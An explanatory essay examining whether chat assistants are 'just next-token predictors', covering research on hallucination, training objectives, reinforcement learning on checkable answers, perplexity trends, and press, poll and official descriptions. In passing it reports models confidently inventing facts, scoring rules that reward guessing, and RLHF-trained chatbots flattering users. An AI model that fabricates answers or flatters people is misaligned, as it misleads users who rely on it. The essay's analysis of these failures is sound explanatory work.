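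The arithmetic is right, but it depends on e staying the same regardless of the answer's length and what the model has already written. Many tokens carry almost no risk of error, such as the second half of a name. If an answer contains five difficult decisions, each with a 10% chance of error, and everything else is routine, it will be correct 59% of the time (0.9^5), whether it is 100 or 1,000 tokens long.

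The formula also assumes that a model never recovers from a mistake. Suppose instead that a model reasoning its way to an answer goes wrong with probability 0.01 at each token and, once wrong, recovers with probability 0.1 at each token. The chance that it is on the right track at a given moment then settles at 0.1/(0.1 + 0.01), or about 91%, instead of falling towards zero. Recovering can be as simple as writing "wait, that's wrong" and continuing from there.

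Tests have mostly contradicted the formula, which assumes a constant error rate per token. In the journal version of the cipher study, GPT-4 decoded messages more accurately when asked to write out its steps. The weights were the same and the answers were longer, so a constant error rate would have lowered its accuracy.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, report a similar contrast between two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", the ordinary chat model V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. The reasoning model R1 wrote much more, spelling the word out and checking each letter, and correctly answered 1. R1's longer training may have helped in other ways too, so this is weaker evidence than GPT-4's improvement.

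These results come from tasks in which extra tokens help. LeCun's argument is still reasonable for a long answer in which every step is risky and the model can't check any of them. But whether those conditions hold depends on the task and the model's skill, so we can't infer it from the output claim alone.

### A task that next-token training teaches badly

Bachmann and Nagarajan asked whether training a model on the true text so far could stop it from learning good next-token probabilities. Arguments like LeCun's allow that a model may have learned good probabilities and place the problem in generating text from them, where one error can lead to another. Bachmann and Nagarajan thought this was the wrong place to look, and complained that people confuse training and generation, which are both called next-token prediction.

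They built a deliberately simple puzzle to find out. Several paths lead out from a starting point, and the model has to list the steps from the start to a given goal. Take a small version with two paths:

- 7 → 2 → 9 → 4
- 7 → 5 → 1 → 8

The model receives the individual links in random order (5–1, 7–2, 1–8 and so on), along with the start (7) and the goal (8). The right answer is 7, 5, 1, 8. Only the first step is hard, because two links lead away from 7. The model could find that step by working backwards from 8 to 1 to 5.

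During training, however, the model sees the correct path up to each position. Given "7, 5", it can find the next step by looking for the link that starts with 5, and given "7, 5, 1" it can do the same with 1. This trick never requires it to look at the goal. It soon gets every step right except the first, which it has to guess. Its loss on that step is log 2, or 0.69, so the average over the three steps is only 0.23. The model didn't learn to look ahead from this remaining loss, though in principle it should have. Once it had learned the trick, the first step alone gave it too little to learn from.

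When the trained models had to produce whole paths for new puzzles, they picked the first step at random and then followed that path without error, often to the wrong end. They were right about half the time when there were two paths and about a fifth of the time when there were five. Bachmann and Nagarajan found this in both transformers and Mamba, a different type of network.

The models made an error at the first token but got the later steps right, so this was not the compounding of errors that LeCun described. Lowering the error rate on the later steps would not help.

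Writing one token at a time doesn't explain the failure either. When Bachmann and Nagarajan reversed the answers, so that the model had to write 8, 1, 5, 7, it learned the task easily. It still predicted and wrote one token at a time, but each step now only required following a single link. Another fix removed the trick by making the model predict the entire path without seeing any of the correct steps. This worked in some of their tests but not all.

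The result concerns the training claim and shows a real weakness of training on next tokens, since a model can reach a low loss while completely failing to look ahead. How far this applies to chat assistants is less clear. The models in the experiment learned only this puzzle and had to answer at once. An assistant that can reason in writing could first list the path backwards and then reverse it. Its developers may also have rewarded it for whole answers it wrote itself, without supplying the correct first step.

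Claude learned to choose a rhyme in advance, yet a model can fail at such a small puzzle. One likely reason is that a poet's rhyme affects many of the words before it, so a model that guesses the rhyme early predicts all of those words a little better. In the puzzle, knowing the goal helps it predict only one token.

### Where false answers come from

Many people explain a chatbot's false statements by saying that it only predicts plausible words. Kalai and colleagues, from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, agree that pretraining causes such errors but explain differently why they persist. They call a confident, plausible falsehood a hallucination. For example, they asked DeepSeek's V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, although his birthday is in the autumn.

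Birthdays are hard for a model to learn because they follow no pattern. A model can learn to spell a word it has rarely seen, since spelling has rules, but it can't work out a person's birthday from their name. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, one should expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if every statement in that text is true.

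The figure comes from an idea of Alan Turing's. If a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds and 20 of them are the only one of their species on the list, the chance that the next bird will be a new species is roughly 20%. Likewise, if many facts appear only once in the training data, there are probably many more that don't appear at all. A good text predictor can't avoid the problem by declining to answer, because people who write about birthdays usually state the date, and a model that matches their writing will state one too.

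They support this by comparing writing with the easier task of judging whether a statement is true. They imagine giving a model an equal mix of true statements and random false ones, and counting it as accepting any statement to which it gives more than a certain probability. Roughly, the model's error rate as a writer must be at least twice its error rate as a judge:

error rate ≥ 2 × (judging error rate) − (true statements / false statements) − δ

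Here δ measures how badly calibrated the model is, and pretraining tends to make it small. A model with no information about one person's birthday might give each of the 365 dates the same probability. Used as a judge, it can't distinguish the true date from the others and rejects them all, so it misclassifies half the mix. The formula then gives 2 × 0.5 − 1/364 − 0, or 99.7%. The model would be wrong just as often, 364 times in 365, if it wrote a date at random.

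Kalai and colleagues note, under the heading "Not merely autocomplete", that their argument does not depend on a model writing one token at a time. They argue that base models make these errors because training fits them to the distribution of human text, and that a model that learned to fit it in some other way would make them too. Their result therefore supports a broad form of the training claim, but does not support blaming the output procedure.

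It also fits the cipher researchers' tests, in which all five models were much better at giving the birthdays of people whose names were more probable as text. *PhantomBench* (2026) reviews several studies which found that models invent more about a subject the less often it appears in the pretraining data. Its own test uses questions about concepts that don't exist, and models treat these much as they treat very rare ones.

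A pretrained model's errors don't have to remain in the finished product. Kalai and colleagues point out that anyone could build a system that never hallucinates by combining a calculator with a fixed list of answers and having it say "I don't know" to everything else. Post-training removes some errors, such as common misconceptions, but the researchers argue that it leaves many others because developers want good scores on tests that reward guessing.

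"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten popular tests of language models. Nine of them marked each answer right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". On those tests, even a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right scores higher on average than admitting ignorance, so a model that always guessed would outscore an otherwise identical one that admitted when it was unsure.

Kalai and colleagues make a good argument about incentives, but they didn't train one model under each rule and compare how often the models made things up. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that human raters often prefer a confident answer to a hesitant one, so a reward model may learn to favour confidence too. But developers can reward humility instead, as OpenAI did when it told InstructGPT's raters to value it.

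If scoring does encourage guessing, the training claim explains only part of the problem. Someone who thinks of an assistant as autocomplete would correctly expect it to be unreliable about obscure people, but would have no reason to expect that changing how its answers are scored could make it more honest.

Kalai and colleagues propose tests that penalize wrong answers but not "I don't know". Each test would specify a confidence threshold, t. A correct answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points. If t is 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. A model that is 95% sure should answer, because its expected score is 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points. A model that is 70% sure should say it doesn't know, because its expected score from answering is −2 points.

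## 2025 to 2026: the description in the press, in polls and in official guidance

Journalists went on describing chat assistants as word predictors while developers were adding a kind of training that has even less to do with predicting text. It uses problems whose answers a program can check, such as sums with known results or coding tasks with tests. OpenAI's o1 was an early product of this approach, though McCoy and colleagues still found traces of pretraining in it.

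### Training on answers a program can check

For each problem, the model writes several attempts, including its reasoning. A program compares each final answer with the known one and scores it 1 if right and 0 if wrong. In a common version of the method, training then makes the attempts that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. If 2 of 8 attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so each right attempt is 0.75 above it and each wrong one is 0.25 below. Training raises the probability of every token in the right attempts, including any wasted steps. If all 8 are right or all 8 are wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem.

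As with RLHF, the training program has no true next token to compare with the model's. An attempt that reaches the right answer earns 1 point, whether it gets there directly or after correcting a mistake.

This kind of training also weakens an older argument about truth. *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, written by philosophers for Scientific American, mentioned that human trainers refine a chatbot's predictions, but it treated token-by-token prediction as the basis of the whole technology and objected that "nothing about the process checks whether the text is true". For mathematics and code, a program now checks the answer during training. It doesn't check anything while the assistant is talking to a user, and nobody can write such a program for most of what people ask about. A model can also be rewarded for a right answer that it reached by bad reasoning.

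Developers have been trying to extend the method to less clear-cut tasks. The interview outline in The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Yann Dubois* describes reasoning training in 2026 as moving from verifiable rewards to "messy user utility". Usefulness is much harder to grade than arithmetic, so the shift may bring back some of the problems of training on human approval.

Reinforcement learning took less than 2% as much computing as pretraining for InstructGPT in 2022. DeepSeek reported in December 2025 that post-training its V3.2 model took more than 10% as much computing as pretraining. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it showed a chart in which reinforcement learning used about as much computing as pretraining. Few companies publish the split, so there is no dependable figure for the leading assistants of late 2026, but it is no longer safe to assume that nearly all training is text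 prediction.

These shares overstate how much a model learns from reinforcement learning. Much of the computing goes into generating the model's attempts, and an attempt thousands of tokens long may receive only one score, whereas pretraining scores the model on every token.

### OpenAI's case for measuring prediction

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that prediction was still the main source of AI's abilities (Pachocki, 2026). He wrote that the methods for building AI systems are mostly "harnessing" intelligence that comes from training a compressor, or equivalently a predictor, on a very large body of data. He proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards, and he published OpenAI's own figures although they would help its competitors.

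Ted Chiang had also called ChatGPT a compressed copy of the web in 2023, and he gave this as a reason to doubt that it understood anything. Pachocki starts from nearly the same premise but treats better compression as a sign of more intelligence. Like Hinton, he therefore supports a broad claim about training but rejects the claim that chat assistants are nothing more than autocomplete.

The figures cover 13 base models OpenAI has trained since GPT-3.5. OpenAI tested them on a fixed set of text from its own code, held out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the average loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, perplexity fell 2% a year in the first period and 14% a year in the second. Raschka took the data as confirmation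 that pretraining had not plateaued.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the base models behind GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same, though almost three years separated them. He concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. So for most of the time that reporters were explaining ChatGPT as a next-word predictor, it became much more capable while its base models hardly got better at predicting the next word. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

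The graph may be unreliable. OpenAI admits that it held out only a small amount of text, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. OpenAI also changed how its models cut text into tokens, which alone can change the score. If a model has losses of 1 and 2 on two neighbouring tokens, its average loss is 1.5. If those tokens are joined into one, the loss is 3, although the model predicts the text equally well. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the graph may not correct for this.

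In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much models improve for reasons not captured by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. He compared the scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, with how well their base models predicted text. The scores came from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of ability. Among models whose base models predicted text equally well, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of that pace (95% interval 35% to 75%) would have been possible without any better text prediction.

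Ord had also worried that OpenAI tested its models only on code, which recent models train on more heavily. Ivanov got much the same result with code, web text and other material. He isn't sure the result applies to closed models such as OpenAI's, and because it is a correlation, it doesn't prove what caused the gains. But it fits badly with both the idea that text prediction explains everything about these systems and the idea that text prediction no longer matters.

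Ivanov adds in a footnote that a model that never writes the letter Z has infinite perplexity but can still be as capable as you like. The model gives zero probability to any token containing a Z, so one such token in the test text makes its average loss infinite. This is an extreme version of the tuned model in the 1880 example, which predicted text badly but answered well.

### Harper, Piper and a reader

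On 6 June 2025, The Atlantic published Tyler Austin Harper's "What Happens When People Don't Understand How AI Works". Harper called language models "impressive probability gadgets" that companies had trained on nearly the whole internet. He wrote that they produce text by making "statistically informed guesses about which lexical item is likely to follow another", and that they "do not, cannot, and will not" understand anything.

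The words about guessing contain the output claim, which is right, and suggest the function claim. The words about the internet are the training claim, which leaves out the training after pretraining. The last sentence is the "nothing more" claim, and "cannot, and will not" extends it to systems that nobody had built yet. Harper could not establish that forecast just by knowing how the chatbots of 2025 produced text.

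Harper mostly wrote about what happens to people who misunderstand chatbots, and his concerns don't depend on how a chatbot picks its words. According to a Dutch summary of the essay, *The Atlantic 06-06-25 What happens when people don't understand how AI works*, his main example was people who come to believe a chatbot is a divine guide. He also objected to companies selling artificial friends and therapists, because friendship requires give and take with another person.

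Next-word prediction is also a poor explanation of Harper's main example. Many people on the web would tell a self-declared prophet that he was talking nonsense, and a good predictor of web text would often do the same. A chatbot that keeps agreeing has probably learned to do so from human ratings. The blogger jsr6720, who quoted Harper in *AI and the man behind the curtain*, called the statistical description an oversimplification that gets to the heart of the matter, then warned that "the machine is trained to reinforce your sentiment". The warning is about post-training, and it is more useful than the statistical description to someone whose chatbot keeps agreeing with him.

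Kelsey Piper replied in The Argument in early 2026, calling the idea that AIs only predict the next word "highbrow misinformation". Joseph Heath coined the term for climate claims that circulate among well-informed readers and are rarely technically false but always misleading. Piper then explained how instruction-tuning and reinforcement learning turn a base model into an assistant, using GPT-2 as an example of a base model that had received neither.

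Piper is right about the training claim, but she goes too far in calling Harper's sentence about guessing the next item simply false of ChatGPT, which does draw each token from a probability distribution. She also writes that almost all the intelligent behaviour of AIs comes from the work done after pretraining. Pachocki's view is close to the opposite, and the evidence is mixed. The chat version of Llama 2 mostly chose tokens that its base model already ranked first, but in the Alibaba team's experiment, a small number of changed tokens accounted for most of the gain in mathematics.

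One of her arguments is that a chatbot can produce very surprising text on request. She asks how it could do this if it can only give the likeliest next token. But surprising words are likely after a request for surprising words, so a good predictor would produce them too. The argument works only against someone who thinks the model always picks words that are common in English.

Her evidence about what Claude can do is better. She asked Claude to find a base model that would run on her laptop, and within five minutes it had installed GPT-2. In another tab, it was modifying a video game for her and had already added three dozen minor characters. When the game crashed, she told Claude there was a screenshot on her desktop, and it found the image, read the error message and fixed the fault. This is one user's experience, but unlike an account of training, it is direct evidence about the "nothing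 more" claim.

Piper proposes describing assistants instead as machines for interpreting text and finding the response that will get "the highest approval from their creators". She calls this far more accurate, and as a summary of training it is. But approval, like prediction, is a training objective, so using it to explain what the trained system does would repeat the levels error.

She also advises readers to predict Claude's behavior by asking what a very smart and motivated person would do. That probably works for many office tasks, but it would have mispredicted GPT-4o's result on the cipher test, where the model wrote out a correct table of letters and then used it wrongly.

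A reader replied to Piper that Harper was right and that "All LLMs in all stages of production are next token predictors". The reader argued that fine-tuning shifts the distribution of predictions, that the hidden part of the prompt shifts it further, and that almost all the information is in the base model. The reader added that companies hide the text around the user's message so that the output sounds like a character speaking, and that jailbreaking "destroys the illusion".

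This is correct for most assistants as a statement of the output claim, and Korbak and colleagues' mathematics supports the word "shift". But the reader omits that after such a shift, the probabilities no longer estimate how documents continue. Where the information is located doesn't settle much either. A base model may contain every fact needed for a proof and still seldom write the proof, and training that makes it do so reliably adds something users care about.

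The reader's disagreement with Piper was most useful once they stopped talking about prediction. The reader had asked Claude to add a major feature to a program, found several bugs, spent a long time tracking down subtler ones, and came out about even compared with doing the work alone. If AI was good at writing software, the reader asked, where was all the new software? Counting programs can answer that question. Scott Alexander's reply to similar readers described nested levels and returned to the older question of what prediction implies.

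### A book, two essays and a course

Harper drew on two books from 2025, Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* and Emily Bender and Alex Hanna's *The AI Con*. Bender and Hanna argue that much of the AI industry rests on exaggerated and misleading claims. Whether they are right about hype and labour is a separate question from how well, if at all, chatbots reason.

In *They Are Brilliant Plagiarists, Tireless Bullshitters, and Persuasive Imposters*, a review of *The AI Con*, James Gleick traces today's systems back to a 1950 experiment by the mathematician Claude Shannon. Shannon had people guess the next letter of a text to find out how much they knew about English without being aware of it. Predicting the letters well was a sign of knowledge, though more of English spelling and phrasing than of the world.

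Bender has since used a phrase that doesn't mention prediction, "synthetic text generating machines", which Bender and Katz (2026) say can mislead people. Unlike "autocomplete", the phrase fits a tuned assistant as well as a base model, and it fits a diffusion model that fills in 256 tokens together. It also gives no grounds for concluding that such a machine can't reason, which would need a separate argument. Bender and Katz also take up the retort "how do I know that you're not just a stochastic parrot?" and follow it with definitions of dehumanization. Their concern there is how people talk about other people, which doesn't depend on what happens inside a chatbot.

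Ted Chiang returned to the subject in The Atlantic in June 2026. *Ted Chiang argues an LLM chatbot is as conscious as Microsoft Word* (Toohey, 2026) summarises his thought experiment. Chiang asks readers to imagine giving a model the opening line of a conversation between Julius Caesar and Genghis Khan. The model writes the dialogue, and nobody thinks it has created two conscious men. Chiang then replaces the two characters with a helpful chatbot and a user, lets a person type the user's lines, and says that nothing fundamental has changed.

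This is the character view, which describes a chat assistant better than the earlier comparison to a blurry copy because it explains why the user has a character to talk to. The example fits a base model best, since a tuned assistant needs no opening line and developers have repeatedly rewarded its side of the dialogue. Chiang's conclusion is about consciousness, and a system could plan a poem without being conscious.

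Today in Tabs' *A.I. Isn't People* takes a harder line. It objects to a journalist's statement that nobody really understands how language models work, and points to a working model that the programmer Andrej Karpathy wrote in 200 lines of code. It describes the differences between that program and the big companies' models as "all just differences of scale and efficiency". But rewarding a model for whole answers is a different training objective, and increasing the scale doesn't add it. Knowing the code also isn't enough to know what the trained weights do. The two models that learned the 100 sums, for example, could have had the same code, but one of them couldn't add 12 and 7.

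Bergstrom and West's online course, with examples from January 2025, contains both sides of this dispute in one lesson. They first ask readers to complete a sentence about a horse and a cow returning home. Most people say "barn", and so does ChatGPT. They call it a "marketing masterstroke" that companies present this as a chat window instead of autocomplete. Then they explain RLHF, which they blame for the models' flattery. They write that a chatbot will hardly ever say "dude, I just explained that to you", but will often tell you that you have asked a great question.

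That example counts against Bergstrom and West's claim, a few paragraphs later, that an LLM tries to guess what words would have followed your question if it had been in the training data. People often write things like "dude, I just explained that to you" on forums, so a system that continued text as the web does would write them fairly often too. A reader who believed the claim would expect rudeness, or another question, and would have no reason to be wary of praise. The explanation of RLHF is therefore the more valuable part of the lesson for anyone who uses a chatbot to judge their own work.

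### What Americans think chatbots do

The autocomplete description is much less common among the public than in magazines. The Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research polled 2,301 American adults in August 2025, with a margin of error of 3.2 points. Mishra (2026), in *How do people think AI works*, analysed their data. Asked what a chatbot is doing when it answers, people chose as follows:

| | Share of adults |
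|---|---|
| Looking up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| Guessing what words should come next, from patterns it learned | 28% |
| Following a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| Passing on what a human in the background writes | 6% |

Mishra scores the second answer as correct, and it is the best of the four. Using chatbots doesn't seem to teach people this, since 27% of regular users chose that answer and 44% chose the database. Mishra worries that people who think a chatbot looks up verified facts will trust it too much. For them, "it's autocomplete" would be an improvement, because they would learn from it that the chatbot isn't retrieving a stored answer.

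People who chose the second answer don't necessarily believe the "nothing more" claim. The poll had no question about whether a system that guesses words could also reason, and Hinton might well have picked the same option as Harper. So 28% is probably too high an estimate of how many people think chatbots are *just* autocomplete. Piper's term "highbrow" suggests that educated readers hold the view most often, but the poll offers only weak evidence of that. College graduates did better on a separate question about how AI learns to write, which doesn't mean they believe AI can't think.

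The separate question also has a problem, because its scoring credits only the answer about pretraining. Mishra counts the 39% who said that AI read huge amounts of text as right, and the 23% who said that people typed in answers to millions of questions as wrong. "Millions" is too many for InstructGPT, which learned from about 13,000 prompts with example answers. But people did type in those answers, and others ranked tens of thousands of sets of replies. A respondent who knew about post-training might have hesitated between the two options.

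Half of the adults (51%) knew that AI systems can make things up, with non-users slightly ahead of users, by 52% to 49%. These figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that people trust chatbots because they think chatbots look up answers in a database. In the AP's 2024 poll, most Americans had little confidence in chatbots' answers. A person can believe that a chatbot looks things up and still think it does so badly.

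### Journals, courts and government guidance

In July 2026, the psychologist Zhicheng Lin published a list of six common misconceptions about language models in the journal PNAS Nexus. The first is "just autocomplete". The others include the beliefs that chatbots give the average of the internet and that they only repeat memorised text, as well as two opposite beliefs about whether they think like people. Lin identifies what is true in each misconception and which distinction it blurs. "Just autocomplete" correctly describes how base models learn but is not a full account of the finished product.

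Lin's main evidence is about tools. A system called GeneGPT gave the model Codex access to genetics databases and scored 0.83 on a test of genetics questions, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. "The predictor is unchanged; the system is not", he writes. This shows that one can't judge a product from the model alone. But Lin still calls the description accurate "at the mechanistic level". If "predictor" means something that forecasts text, that isn't quite right, because a tuned model no longer forecasts text well, even without tools.

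Lin then applied his list to publishers' rules for authors, as they stood on 1 April 2026. The Association for Psychological Science warns that language models can generate content that is "linguistically but not scientifically plausible". He reads this as the autocomplete mistake, because it contrasts language with science and ignores the possibility that a system checks its sources. That seems harsh, since the association wrote "can" and chatbots do produce such content.

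His criticism of another sentence is stronger. Both the association and the publisher Sage tell authors that these systems are "unable to replicate human creative and critical thinking". That is a version of the "nothing more" claim, stated as fact in a policy about disclosure. Editors can require authors to check their references without it, and it will look odd to an author whose chatbot has found a mistake in a proof.

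Lin finds that the policies hardly mention fine-tuning or RLHF. As a result, they warn authors about invented or copied text but not about flattery, which matters a good deal to someone who asks a chatbot whether a manuscript is ready to submit. The wording may not affect authors' behaviour much. Lin cites an analysis in which about 70% of journals had a policy on AI, and AI-assisted writing rose about as much in those journals as in the rest.

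The judiciary's 2025 guidance for judges in England and Wales includes a version of the description. It says that public chatbots don't take their answers from authoritative databases, and that their output is the combination of words the model predicts to be most likely, which may not be the most accurate answer. The first point corrects the most common mistake in the Searchlight poll. The second is the function claim, which fits a base model better than a chatbot, but the difference doesn't matter to a judge deciding whether to trust a citation.

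Invented citations are the strongest argument for the simple warning. After lawyers in the American case *Mata v. Avianca* relied on fabricated citations from a chatbot, some courts ordered lawyers to disclose or certify their use of AI. Lin objects that some of these orders regulate the use of AI in general instead of the actual risk. An order to look up every case before citing it would address that risk no matter how the text was produced.

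Calling a chatbot autocomplete can also help keep responsibility with people. The Scientific American article warned that talk of a chatbot "hallucinating" would shift blame away from its programmers and users. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline suggested that its chatbot might be responsible for its own false statements. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline liable. It did not need to decide what a language model is, since a company may be liable for what an employee tells customers even though the employee understands what he is saying.

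Lin prefers the Generative AI Profile from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It distinguishes pretrained, adapted and deployed systems, and calls for developers to document fine-tuning, connections to outside sources and monitoring after release. Someone who followed it would have to record what a company rewarded, which the word "autocomplete" gives no reason to ask about. Official language can also err the other way, by describing models as if they were people, and Lin mentions studies that found this in UNESCO's guidance.

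### Forecasts made from the description

Warnings about particular mistakes have held up better than forecasts of what a text predictor could never do. In their course, Bergstrom and West warn readers not to conclude from impressive results that language models are "capable of logical reasoning". In May 2026, as The Decoder reported, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős posed in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. By July, someone using Anthropic's model Fable had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. The mathematician Terence Tao noted that the counterexample was very quick to check and highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

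Neither result appeared in the training text, so neither model can have produced its result by recall. A defender of the description can still say that the models wrote their mathematics one token at a time and first learned mathematics by predicting what people had written about it. Both claims may well be true, but they would be equally true if the models had failed. The results also don't refute Bender and Koller's argument about meaning, because the octopus in their thought experiment might prove a theorem about points in a plane and still not know what a coconut is.
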